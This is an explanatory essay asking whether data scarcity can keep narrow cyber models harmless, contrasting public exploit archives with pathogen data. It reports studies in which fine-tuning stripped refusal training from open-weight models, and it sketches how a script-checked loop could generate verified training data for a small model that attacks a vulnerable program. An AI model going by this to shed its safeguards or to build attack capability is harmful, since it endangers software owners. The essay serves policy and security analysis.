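# Public exploit data and the limits on narrow cyber models: why cybersecurity differs from biology

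## The data-scarcity argument and the terms needed to test it

An AI model gets its abilities from its training data. A model trained on protein sequences learns regularities of proteins, and one trained on program code learns to program. Some researchers in biosecurity, the field concerned with deliberate and accidental outbreaks of disease, therefore argue that keeping the most dangerous data away from models will keep small specialised models harmless, even when anyone can copy them. Computer security has its own worry about small models trained to break into software, but security researchers routinely publish descriptions of software flaws, demonstrations of them and working attack tools. If a small model becomes dangerous only by learning from dangerous data, can scarce data keep it harmless? And how much of that protection is left in a field where so much of the data is published?

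Narrow models are small models, usually open-weight, that someone has trained further on one domain. This further training, called fine-tuning, either gives the model example answers or rewards it for succeeding at tasks. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and then run or retrain it. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it, but others can easily undo that training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing protections. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI retrained the company's own open model, gpt-oss, until it refused almost nothing, and it kept its general ability. After a release, the remaining obstacles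 for a malicious user are therefore gaps in what the model learned and a lack of data to fill them.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

An invented program called Mantel runs digital picture frames, and each picture has a caption. The programmers set aside room for 100 characters but forgot to make the program reject longer captions. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. The CVE Program, which catalogues such flaws, also requires in its glossary, *Terminology*, that exploiting the flaw damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of something.

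A tester named Ana finds the flaw in March. The company doesn't know about it, so it is a zero-day, a vulnerability that its vendor does not yet know of or has not fixed. Ana makes a picture with a 300-character caption, and the frame freezes. Her picture is a proof of concept because it demonstrates that someone can trigger the flaw, but it does nothing beyond freezing the frame. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain an effect such as access or control. For Mantel, it would be a picture that let a stranger browse the owner's album. Turning a proof of concept into an exploit may take a lot of work, and with some flaws nobody ever manages it. People use "proof of concept" loosely, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* applies it to code that would allow exploitation, which is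 much more than Ana's picture does.

Ana tells the company. An organisation with the authority to do so, which can be the vendor itself, assigns the flaw an identifier and publishes a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record. According to CISA, a published record must contain the identifier, a prose description and at least one public reference. NIST (2022), the US standards institute, explains that the identifier lets two parties be sure they mean the same flaw. Mantel's record might be one sentence saying that long captions crash versions before 2.4, plus a link. It need not include Ana's picture. In April the company releases version 2.4 with the patch, a change that adds the missing check. The flaw is now an n-day, a vulnerability already disclosed, and it can still be exploited on every frame whose owner has not updated.

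Anyone who reads the record now knows about the flaw. Triggering it also requires the right kind of picture and a frame running a vulnerable version of the software. To use the flaw in an attack, an intruder needs an exploit, a frame whose owner has not updated it, a way to deliver the picture, and something worth gaining from the attack.

AI systems run into these gaps in practice. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) reports a test of three agents, which are language models with software that lets them run commands, on 80 real CVEs in web software. The agents did reasonably well on flaws in simple libraries but consistently failed on flaws in services with several components. Complicated configurations and login barriers often meant that they could run exploit code but not trigger the vulnerability. CISA, in turn, distinguishes triggering a vulnerability from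 using it in an attack. It keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and it does not accept scanning, security research or a proof of concept as grounds for an entry. CISA says a public proof of concept can raise the odds of an attack but does not show that one has happened or will happen.

### The argument in four premises

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for biology in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They sort pathogen data into five tiers. The lowest tier has no restrictions and covers the vast majority of biological data, while the highest covers data on virus variants with enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion. They write that data controls may be "among the most high-leverage interventions available". A developer can also act alone by filtering data, which means removing chosen documents before a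 model is first trained. The AI company Anthropic describes its filtering work as tackling the risk "at its source".

Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. A specialist's dangerous ability comes from data about its domain.
2. Those data are few, and the parties that hold them can withhold them.
3. Nobody can cheaply remake the data that are missing.
4. General ability does not make up for their absence.

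Bloomfield and colleagues explicitly assume that ability comes from domain data. For instance, they assume that a model needs sequences from human-infecting viruses before it can generate realistic ones, and they cite two biological models that did worse on virus tasks after their developers left viral data out. They acknowledge that their tiers would need revision if models can generalise well enough from large volumes of a limited data type. The clearest refutation would be two models that perform equally well and differ only in that one was trained without the domain data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* offers a partial counterexample from biology. It reports that Evo 2, a genome model trained on filtered data, can still predict something about the effects of mutations, though with a correlation of only about 0.2, which is far too weak for reliable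 misuse.

Control is the easiest premise to check, because a single public copy that nobody can recall refutes it for that data. This is why the biosecurity proposals focus on new data. Bloomfield and colleagues want to govern newly created data before developers can get them. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wants managed access to the very large datasets that laboratories will generate in coming years, but leaves open how broad the control must be. Filtering also depends on control, because removing documents from an open-weight model's training set does little if users can download the same documents and train the model on them.

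Whether someone could remake the data depends partly on money. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands at little extra cost, so a lack of computing power will not stop them. They think good data "may become a key bottleneck". Their example is WMDP, a set of documents and test questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, which cost its makers over $200,000. They admit that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effect in training. A government could easily afford $200,000, so the expense would hold back only some actors. A cheap substitute that trained a model about as well, perhaps one written by another model, would refute the premise that good data is a bottleneck.

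The last premise drew the sharpest objection. Replying to the online announcement of *Deep Ignorance*, a reader argued that a model might rebuild the missing knowledge from ordinary physics and chemistry plus scattered hints, and that preventing this would mean severely impairing its general reasoning. A general model that did the dangerous task without being trained on the specialist data would prove the reader right.

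Cybersecurity makes that objection harder to dismiss, because attacking software depends so much on understanding it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge from a small share of documents and fails on general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear which of these exploitation resembles. In the same online thread, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien called it "plausibly difficult" to remove offensive cyber knowledge without harming ordinary software engineering, but added that he had once thought the same about biology.

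The argument needs all four premises, but the consequences depend on which one fails. The worst case is that only control fails, because the data then matter and everyone has them. If the data turn out to be easy to recreate, withholding them still provides some delay. If general ability is enough without the data, the effort spent guarding them was misdirected.

### Four answers for cybersecurity

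The most direct objection to the data-scarcity argument is that the data are already public, so there is nothing left to withhold. In *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, an essay from April 2026, the security researcher Mathias Payer attributes the jump in AI exploitation skill to what agents have learned from research papers, conference talks and many write-ups of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which players recover a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. Thomas Ptacek goes further in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, arguing that the weights of frontier models, the most capable ones, already contain every documented class of bug on which exploit developers build.

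Others accept that the documents are public but argue that verified practice data is scarce. A write-up explains how somebody solved a problem, but it usually leaves out the trajectory, which is the step-by-step record of reasoning, commands and responses, including dead ends. It also does not supply an environment, a sealed and resettable computer set-up in which a model can try an attack and have the result checked. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) holds that a scarcity of high-quality training data "fundamentally limits" open cyber agents, because most competitions take their vulnerable systems offline afterwards. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), by the same group, states that scalable environments "remain scarce" and that an experienced practitioner can need up to an hour to set up a single challenge. Both papers then build the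 missing material from public archives, so the scarcity is a limit only to the extent that this substitute material is poor.

A third group attributes the limit to the model's general ability to plan over many steps, use tools and recover from mistakes. Zhuo and colleagues cite this weakness in open models alongside the data shortage, though they consider the shortage more critical. Wallace and colleagues provide the main evidence. They assumed an adversary with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and fine-tuned gpt-oss for cybersecurity with OpenAI's best methods. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model of that period, and fine-tuning on example answers proved "minimally effective". Ptacek also emphasizes general ability. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in April, he expects much high-impact vulnerability research to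 come from simply pointing an agent at source code, and he credits frontier models with an understanding of how vast bodies of code fit together, which they did not learn from collections of exploits.

The remaining answer places the limit in attackers' operations rather than in the model. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and work at larger scale, which requires automating their whole tradecraft. Such attackers may not be short of exploits. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, attackers had used fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities, in data going back to 2019. This could mean that they already have more flaws than they need, or that they pass over most flaws because good exploits are too hard to write.

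These answers conflict less than they seem to, and more than one may be right, for different tasks. People who point to public documents deny the premise of control. Those who point to practice data keep the argument but apply it to different data. The general-ability camp doubts that the skill comes from domain data. The operations camp can accept all four premises and still deny that a skilled model means a successful attack.

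### What each kind of evidence can show

Counts of public records are relevant to control but to little else. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CVE system held over 337,000 records by March 2026, but a record can contain as little detail as Mantel's, and the count doesn't measure what a model could learn from them.

Withholding experiments directly test whether a capability depends on particular data. Researchers either filter the data out before training or use unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. To interpret the results, they need a matching model trained with no data withheld. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that retraining Evo 2 on the excluded viral genomes improved some abilities, but that nobody knows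 how it would have performed if its developers had never filtered the data. O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model for comparison, but they tested with multiple-choice questions, which measure knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a task.

In a training experiment, researchers fine-tune a model on a dataset and score it before and after. A gain is evidence that the data help, but it doesn't show that a lack of such data was limiting the model, since the model may mainly have learned the task's format or how to use its tools. A failure to improve is also ambiguous, because a better training method might have succeeded with the same data.

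Benchmarks differ in which step they measure. Chen and colleagues had a language model grade written exploits against a rubric, without running them, so a high score is closer to evidence of knowing than of triggering. CyberGym, a benchmark built on real flaws, measures triggering, mostly of memory errors in C and C++ programs. It requires an input that crashes the vulnerable program but not the patched version. Scoring in a CTF requires a real effect, but on a system that somebody designed to be broken. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues treat a poor score on their tests as strong evidence that a model lacks skills an autonomous attack would need, but they do not treat a good score as proof that it is dangerous. A poor score is strong evidence only if the testers tried as hard as an attacker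 would.

Real attacks are the most direct evidence of harm, but also the least controlled. CISA requires reliable evidence of exploitation before it lists a flaw as exploited, so the list misses attacks that nobody noticed, while a failed attempt against a decoy machine counts as exploitation. Intrusion logs also don't record what data trained any model the intruder used.

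## What is published about software flaws, and how much of it is usable

Different organisations keep several public archives of software flaws for different purposes. The largest archives have the least detail about how to exploit the flaws, and the archives of working attack code are much smaller.

### From one-sentence records to ready-made attacks

CVE records are the largest and fastest-growing layer, and had passed 337,000 by March 2026. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which uses the CVE Program's own files, lists 4,275 new records for January 2026 and 17,004 for October, four times as many as in October 2025. Its monthly figures for 2026 total about 100,900 by 21 November, consistent with *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026), which reported that milestone three days earlier. Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August,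 according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), while Epoch AI's August figure is 12,252. The two tallies can differ by almost a fifth in a single month, but both show disclosures at least doubling between January and August.

Part of the growth in CVE records comes from changes in how organisations assign identifiers, so twice as many records does not mean that the world learned twice as much about attacking software. Over 460 organisations could assign CVE identifiers in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025), and their practices vary a lot. The Linux project gained the right in February 2024 and, as Epoch AI notes, then assigned identifiers to thousands of bug fixes that it had copied into older versions. In the first four months of 2026, publications ran 46% ahead of the main industry forecast. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast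 Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributes almost all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly expanded their work, and says that software did not suddenly become less secure. SecurityBrief US (2026) describes a 449% rise in GitHub's advisories over a year and a campaign by the security company VulnCheck to assign identifiers to old flaws that had none, but it also lists AI-assisted discovery as a cause.

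By autumn AI looked like the bigger cause. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to AI research. Both accounts can be right, since Gamblin's figures stop in April, before the steepest rise. A few entries don't describe vulnerabilities. Jericho (2026), a blogger who specialises in vulnerability databases, mentions 311 disclosures from 2025 that one commercial database marked "not a vulnerability", often because the bug made a program unstable without giving anyone new access.

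The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, copies every CVE record and adds details to some of them. These details, which NIST calls enrichment, can include a severity score from 0 to 10, a code for the type of mistake, and standard names for the affected products. A copy of NIST's *NVD Dashboard* from April 2024 shows 246,954 records. Two years later the total was 344,738, including 17,476 rejected entries, according to figures that Jericho (2026) copied from the dashboard. Adding Epoch AI's counts for May to November brings the total to roughly 425,000. For Mantel, the picture-frame program with the overlong captions, enrichment would include a score, a code meaning "missing length check" and a list of versions, but not the picture that freezes the frame.

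GitHub, the site where much of the world's open-source code is kept, publishes its own advisories. An advisory typically identifies the affected package, the vulnerable versions and the first fixed version. It often links to the fix as well, which can be more useful to an attacker than the description. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that reproduces known flaws. The agents use these fixes because the changed lines help a model find the flaw and understand its cause. If Mantel were open source, the fix would show where the length check had been missing.

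Archives such as Exploit-DB collect published exploit code. OffSec, a security training company, launched Exploit-DB in November 2009 with a rebuilt copy of an older archive, milw0rm, according to its announcement *Offensive Security Exploit Archive Online* (2009). OffSec's *The Exploit Database Git Repository* describes a collection of exploits and proofs of concept "rather than advisories", intended for vulnerability researchers and for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission. Each entry on OffSec's *Exploit Database* includes the code and its date, title, type, platform and author. The site also keeps papers and shellcode, the short pieces of machine code that many exploits run once they have control.

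According to VulnCheck (2023), Exploit-DB held about 45,000 exploits in March 2023, more than half of them with CVE identifiers. A rival archive, 0day.today, advertised about 38,000, but only about 20% had CVE identifiers. VulnCheck doubted the 38,000 figure, which it could reach only by also counting shellcode.

Metasploit, a free program maintained by the company Rapid7, packages exploits as modules. A user picks a module, enters the address of a target and chooses what should happen after a successful break-in, without needing to understand the flaw being exploited. Rapid7 advertises more than 4,000 vetted exploits in its *Vulnerability & Exploit Database*, all included in Metasploit, and its list of modules had 6,066 entries in June 2025.

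A template for Nuclei, a popular free scanner, is a short text file that specifies a request to send and the reply to expect from a vulnerable system. Volunteers have written thousands of them. Most only detect flaws, so they can teach a model to recognise a vulnerable system but not how to exploit it. Write-ups of capture-the-flag challenges are the most like teaching material, because the author usually explains why each step worked, but they are scattered across personal blogs and competition sites.

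### Why the record is open

In the early 1990s, vendors often did nothing about flaws reported to them. Some of the people who found flaws began posting the details, including exploits, on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. They called this full disclosure. They argued that attackers might already know about a flaw, that users could not protect themselves against flaws they had never heard of, and that only public embarrassment made vendors write patches. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, made the most memorable case against full disclosure in his 2001 essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, arguing that published exploit details had helped people write that year's internet worms.

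The usual compromise is now called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately, waits for a patch, and then publishes, as Ana did with Mantel. Google's Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers founded in 2014, popularized a 90-day deadline. Coordinated disclosure determines when the public learns of a flaw, but not whether anyone should publish an exploit. Ullah and colleagues note that researchers often keep exploit code confidential for ethical reasons. But both camps expect a description of the flaw to come out eventually, while advocates of data controls in biology hope to avoid the equivalent disclosure.

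Defenders have practical uses for a working exploit as well as a description of the flaw. An administrator who has installed a patch can run the exploit to see whether it still works. A company that makes intrusion alarms needs examples of intrusions. With 17,000 new records in a month, security teams can't fix everything, so they need to know which flaws an attacker could really use, and a severity score alone is a poor guide to that. Attackers read the same details. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller, and one of its decoy machines recorded the first attempted attack an hour and 40 minutes after the details appeared in the NVD, according to Clubic.

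Governments have tried to restrict the trade in attack tools. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty states on exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, added controls on systems that create, deliver or direct "intrusion software", and on the technology for developing it. When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the controls in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected that sending a foreign vendor the details of a flaw might require an export licence, and the department dropped the draft. The member states rewrote the controls in 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure and the handling of security incidents, and the American rule issued in October 2021 kept those exemptions. The controls had excluded information that was already public from the start.

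GitHub's attempt to restrict exploit code was smaller and had a similar result. In March 2021 it removed a researcher's proof of concept for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server while intruders were breaking into thousands of unpatched servers. Critics accused GitHub of protecting Microsoft, its parent company. That June, GitHub adopted a policy that explicitly allows exploits and malware posted for research but forbids using the site to deliver an attack in progress. It also reserved the right to restrict a file during widespread abuse.

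In both cases the rule's drafters could not find a way to stop attackers without also stopping defenders, so they exempted research. A stricter rule today could slow the release of new exploits, but it could do little to control old ones. OffSec rebuilt milw0rm's collection, other people keep copies of Exploit-DB on GitHub, and Exploit-DB's licence, the GPL, lets anyone legally copy and redistribute the archive.

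### How much of the record contains a working attack

Most CVE records have no public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder et al., Carnegie Mellon University, 2020) found that roughly 4% had public exploit code within a year. VulnCheck's figures allow a later but cruder estimate. In March 2023, more than half of Exploit-DB's 45,000 exploits, or at least 22,500, had a CVE identifier. The NVD held 246,954 records about a year later, which gives a share of about 9%. Flaws with several exploits inflate this estimate, while exploits that appear only in other archives are missing from it. It also includes exploits published more than a year after the flaw, so it should be higher than the 4%. The number of CVE records has since grown by about 70%, so the share is now lower unless the number of exploits has grown as fast.

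The share shrinks further if we count only exploits that somebody has checked. Rapid7's 4,000 vetted exploits would cover little more than 1% of the NVD's records in April 2026, even if each one matched a different record.

Some of the remaining code is fake, and some of it is malware that targets whoever runs it. In a study first released in 2022, El Yadmani and colleagues at Leiden University examined about 47,000 GitHub repositories offering proofs of concept for flaws from 2017 to 2021, and flagged no more than about a tenth of them as malicious. Such code is a serious danger to a penetration tester in a hurry, but less of one to somebody who only wants text to train a model on. Unless they run it, a fake exploit only adds one bad example to the training data.

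A reliable rate for broken exploits is harder to find, but the time it takes to reproduce flaws gives some idea. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 43 people with security expertise spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or about ten hours per flaw. Missing fields in a CVE record could lower the success rate by up to 44%. Public databases often lack the vulnerable code, the set-up, a working exploit or a way to check that it worked. Ullah and colleagues don't regard this as negligence, since advisories are mainly meant to tell administrators what to update. Their own agents can fill in many of the gaps, so the ten-hour figure reflects how much information the records lack but is a poor guide to the work needed to replace it today.

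Chen and colleagues, a team at Cisco and Michigan State University, ran into the same trouble when they combined CVE records, NVD metadata, GitHub advisories and Exploit-DB code into one training set. They list four defects:

1. The information about a single flaw is scattered across vendors and platforms.
2. No common standard exists, so formats and levels of detail vary among metadata, advisories and exploits.
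3. Many public exploits are poor, with incomplete logic, missing instructions for running them, and irrelevant text mixed in.
4. The flaws differ so much in target, type and severity that the examples have little in common.

Software can largely fix scattered and inconsistent information. Chen and colleagues wrote programs that converted everything to common templates, discarded weak entries by rule, kept exploits that showed the typical signs of their type of flaw, and used a language model to separate code from commentary. The variety of flaws makes training harder to stabilise, but a model that has seen many types should also cope better with a new one. Incomplete exploits are a more serious problem, because sorting cannot restore a missing step. The team had a strong language model rewrite these, with instructions to treat the original exploit as a hint rather than as the truth. Some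 of the information in their training set therefore came from the rewriting model rather than the archive.

The finished set covers over 4,500 CVEs. Exploit-DB had at least 22,500 exploits with an identifier, so very roughly a fifth were kept, though the rules discarded some for reasons unrelated to quality. The set spans 126 categories of weakness, but SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into ordinary input, and memory-handling errors together make up more than a third of it. The severity scores average 7.4 out of 10. Nobody has shown that all 4,500 exploits work, because Chen and colleagues leave testing by execution to future work.

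Even if 99% of CVE records are useless for training, the other 1% still amounts to several thousand examples. For someone fine-tuning a small model, the number of good examples matters more than the percentage of records that are usable. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on their usable examples, with mixed results. A few hundred tested exploits are more useful for this purpose than the 100,000 new records of 2026.

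### The gaps in official enrichment

Official descriptions of software flaws have become less complete as the number of flaws has grown. NIST used to try to enrich every CVE record. In 2025 it enriched nearly 42,000, which NIST (2026) says was 45% more than in any earlier year, but it still fell behind because submissions had risen by 263% since 2020. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, in software the US government uses, and in software a presidential order defines as critical. It labels everything else "Not Scheduled", including the backlog of unenriched records from before March 2026.

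On 15 April the label applied to 123,755 records, more than a third of the database. By 7 May the figure had dropped to 46,788, mostly in steps of just under 20,000. In *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability*, Jericho (2026) asks where the other 77,000 went. They may have moved to "Modified After Enrichment", a category he left out of his comparison as irrelevant. NIST had announced that it would move the records it deferred in 2025 into that category, in batches, over two weeks. If that explains the drop, most of the 77,000 had received their details years ago, and the records still waiting in May made up about 13% of the database.

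New records are less complete. In *Two Months In*, Bos (2026) counted 13,441 CVEs published between 15 April and 15 June. NIST had analysed 6,759 of them, about half, and had given its own severity score to 2,645. Bos's company sells enrichment, so it benefits when the public data looks poor. NIST now normally skips the score when the organisation that filed the record has supplied one, so the missing scores are a smaller problem than they appear. *What NIST's NVD Changes Mean for Vulnerability Management*, from Minimus, another vendor, says that these organisations provide a severity score for about 89% of new CVEs and a weakness type for about 90%, but standard product names for only about 16%. Product names are therefore the biggest gap, and without them a company's software cannot automatically match a new flaw to the machines the company owns.

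That hurts defenders more than it hurts anyone training an attack model, because a severity score helps someone decide what to patch first but contains almost nothing about how an exploit works. Enrichment can still help a model, since the language models that Chen and colleagues tested wrote noticeably better exploits when the prompt included the NVD's metadata. The metadata may also improve. In August, NIST asked for public comments on adapting the NVD to AI-driven research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In September, CISA proposed ways to measure the quality of CVE records, such as how often they need correcting after publication, but set no targets or deadlines (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

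### What stays out of the record

The exploit archives, like most write-ups, leave out dead ends because people submit the version that worked. A model trained on them gets few examples of someone noticing that an approach is hopeless and dropping it, which is a large part of exploit development.

The record also describes flaws one at a time, while an intruder often needs several. SC Media's *Stop patching by score*, a commentary from October 2026, gives the example of two flaws in Cisco equipment. The first gave an outsider an account on the device, and the second turned that account into full control. The second flaw scored only 7.2, which the commentary accepts as accurate, but neither record shows how one flaw makes the other usable. The record shows even less of what the intruder does next. The intruder has to choose which account to steal, decide whether an alarm has gone off, and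 judge whether a server is worth the risk of touching. The evidence for those decisions is in victims' logs and intruders' notes, which neither group has much reason to publish. Incident reports give summaries, usually by investigators who had to guess what the intruder was thinking.

Zero-days are missing from the public record by definition, and the number known privately may be large. Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had helped identify more than ten thousand serious bugs, and Epoch AI notes that not all of these had been publicly reported. Bugs like these normally enter the public record as vendors fix them, so the gap is partly temporary. But bugs that governments and criminals find and keep to themselves may stay secret for years.

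Proprietary software is the other large gap in the public data. In July 2026 Microsoft patched 622 flaws in its monthly release, its highest monthly total up to then, according to Clubic. Each of those flaws can have a good CVE record, but the source code is closed, so the public can't read the fix. A skilled analyst can work out what changed by comparing the program before and after the patch, but this takes longer than reading a few altered lines on GitHub. Software that a bank or a power company writes for its own use rarely appears in the public record. Online services are even harder to study. Google's researchers note that cloud providers often fix flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE identifier, Help Net Security reports. Nobody outside the company can download the old version to see what was wrong.

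## Why biological data are harder to obtain and to replace

Anyone can download most open-source programs, including old versions, and attack a private copy. Someone who does this thousands of times creates new data about attacking software. Keeping data scarce therefore requires stopping people from making more of it as well as guarding what already exists. This is easier in biology, because new biological data usually take much longer to make.

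### How a machine checks an attack

Suppose somebody wants to train a small model to attack Mantel, the picture-frame program, and nobody has published Ana's picture. They install an old version of the program in a sealed environment and give the model the source code. The model produces a picture, and a short script loads it. If the program freezes, the script loads the same picture into version 2.4, which has the patch. If only the old version freezes, the picture almost certainly triggers the flaw that the patch fixed. The script saves the attempt, resets the environment and prompts the model for another picture.

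Nobody has to judge the results. The saved successful attempts can be used as examples for fine-tuning, or the script's result can be used directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. Either way, the model should succeed more often in the next round, which produces more examples. If the goal is access rather than a crash, the script can check for a hidden string instead, as in a capture-the-flag challenge.

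If one attempt costs c and a fraction p of attempts succeed, a verified example costs c/p on average. At ten cents an attempt and one success in a thousand (both figures invented), that is $100. A model that never succeeds produces no examples, so this method can only improve a skill the model already has. Public exploits and write-ups can supply that initial skill. Someone also has to build the environment, which can be most of the work for a real program.

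The script can check only what its author thought to measure. It can detect that a frame froze, but not whether the frame's owner would have noticed the attack.

### What a biological result takes

Suppose a model proposes a change to help an enzyme in washing powder survive hotter water. To find out whether the change works, someone has to order the DNA, put it into bacteria, grow them, extract the enzyme and measure its activity against that of the unchanged enzyme at several temperatures. Biologists call such a measurement an assay. It takes materials, equipment, someone who knows how to use them, and often days or weeks.

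A failed assay is also hard to interpret. The proposed change may be bad, or someone may have spoiled the sample. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as routine in wet laboratories, where people handle biological samples. False positives do more damage when real successes are rare. If 1% of a model's proposals work and the assay wrongly passes 1% of the failures, then 10,000 proposals yield 100 real successes and 99 false ones, so about half of the resulting training examples would be wrong. Repeating the assay would remove most of these errors but would cost more.

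Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and can't infect people. They built and tested 285 designs, of which 16 worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. That is about 18 physical tests for each working design, a good rate for such a difficult task. But each test required newly made DNA and living bacteria, whereas trying again after a failed attack on Mantel requires only a reset.

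Simulation could avoid some of this work. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (2025) points out that computer code is cheap to run and analyse, while experiments are expensive and laborious, so it tests models on simulated biological processes. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes virtual cell models, which predict how a cell would respond, as a "soft" substitute for scarce laboratory checks. But a model trained against a simulator also learns the simulator's mistakes. A copy of Mantel has no such mistakes because it is the same program, and only its settings might differ from those of the frame somebody wants to attack.

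Robots can speed up real experiments. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to its automated laboratory in Boston. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports more than 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day, and roughly 150,000 data points. The cost of making a test protein fell from an earlier record of $698 per gram to $422. People chose the goal, set the limits of the search and supplied better starting materials partway through.

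The protein glows, so an instrument can measure the yield directly. Few of the properties that worry biosecurity researchers are so easy to measure. Measuring how readily a disease spreads between animals, for example, takes time and live animals. A company that owns a robotic laboratory can also refuse a customer, while someone attacking a copy of a program on a laptop needs no one's permission.

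### The two fields side by side

| Property | Attacks on software | Biology of pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the data | Anyone with a computer, including hobbyists and criminals | Mostly laboratories with funding, equipment and trained staff |
| Cost and time of one new data point | Seconds to hours of computing, once an environment exists | Often days to months of work; less where robots can run the assay |
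| Checking success | A script detects a crash or a recovered string | An assay with comparisons and repeats |
| Simulation | A copy matches the original if version and settings match | A simplified model of the organism, with errors of its own |
| Danger to the experimenter | Almost none on a sealed copy | Infection, for those who handle live pathogens |
| Publication | Descriptions usually open; exploits often open too | Sequences usually open; dangerous experimental results disputed |
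| Loss of value | Exploits lose targets as owners install patches | Facts about a pathogen stay true, though immunity changes |

The danger of infection restricts biological work, and software work has no equivalent restriction. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox, and investigators traced the virus to a laboratory in her building. Work on dangerous pathogens now requires containment, which is expensive and gives governments something to inspect.

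How quickly data lose their value depends on how they are used. Every owner who installs Mantel's patch makes Ana's picture less useful to an intruder, but the picture remains just as useful for training because the old version still runs and programmers will forget length checks in other programs. Patching therefore does little to reduce the supply of training data.

Vaccines protect people from a virus, but nobody can patch the virus itself, so data about it stay accurate. The smallpox genomes that scientists published in the early 1990s are as accurate now as they were then. Some biological data do become less relevant, such as measurements of which influenza strains escape people's antibodies, because the strains and the antibodies change. But controls on the most durable data would have to hold for decades.

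### A trial with 153 beginners

If AI could replace laboratory skill, biological data would be easier to produce. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), but it was unclear whether beginners could use such answers to get results in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest randomised trial of its kind.

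From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without human guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

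Participants were given five tasks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus, which were modelled on the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless stand-ins throughout and kept the tasks separate, so the products of one were not used in the next.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked partial progress through 22 stages across four tasks, and a larger share of the AI group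 than of the other group reached each of 21 stages.

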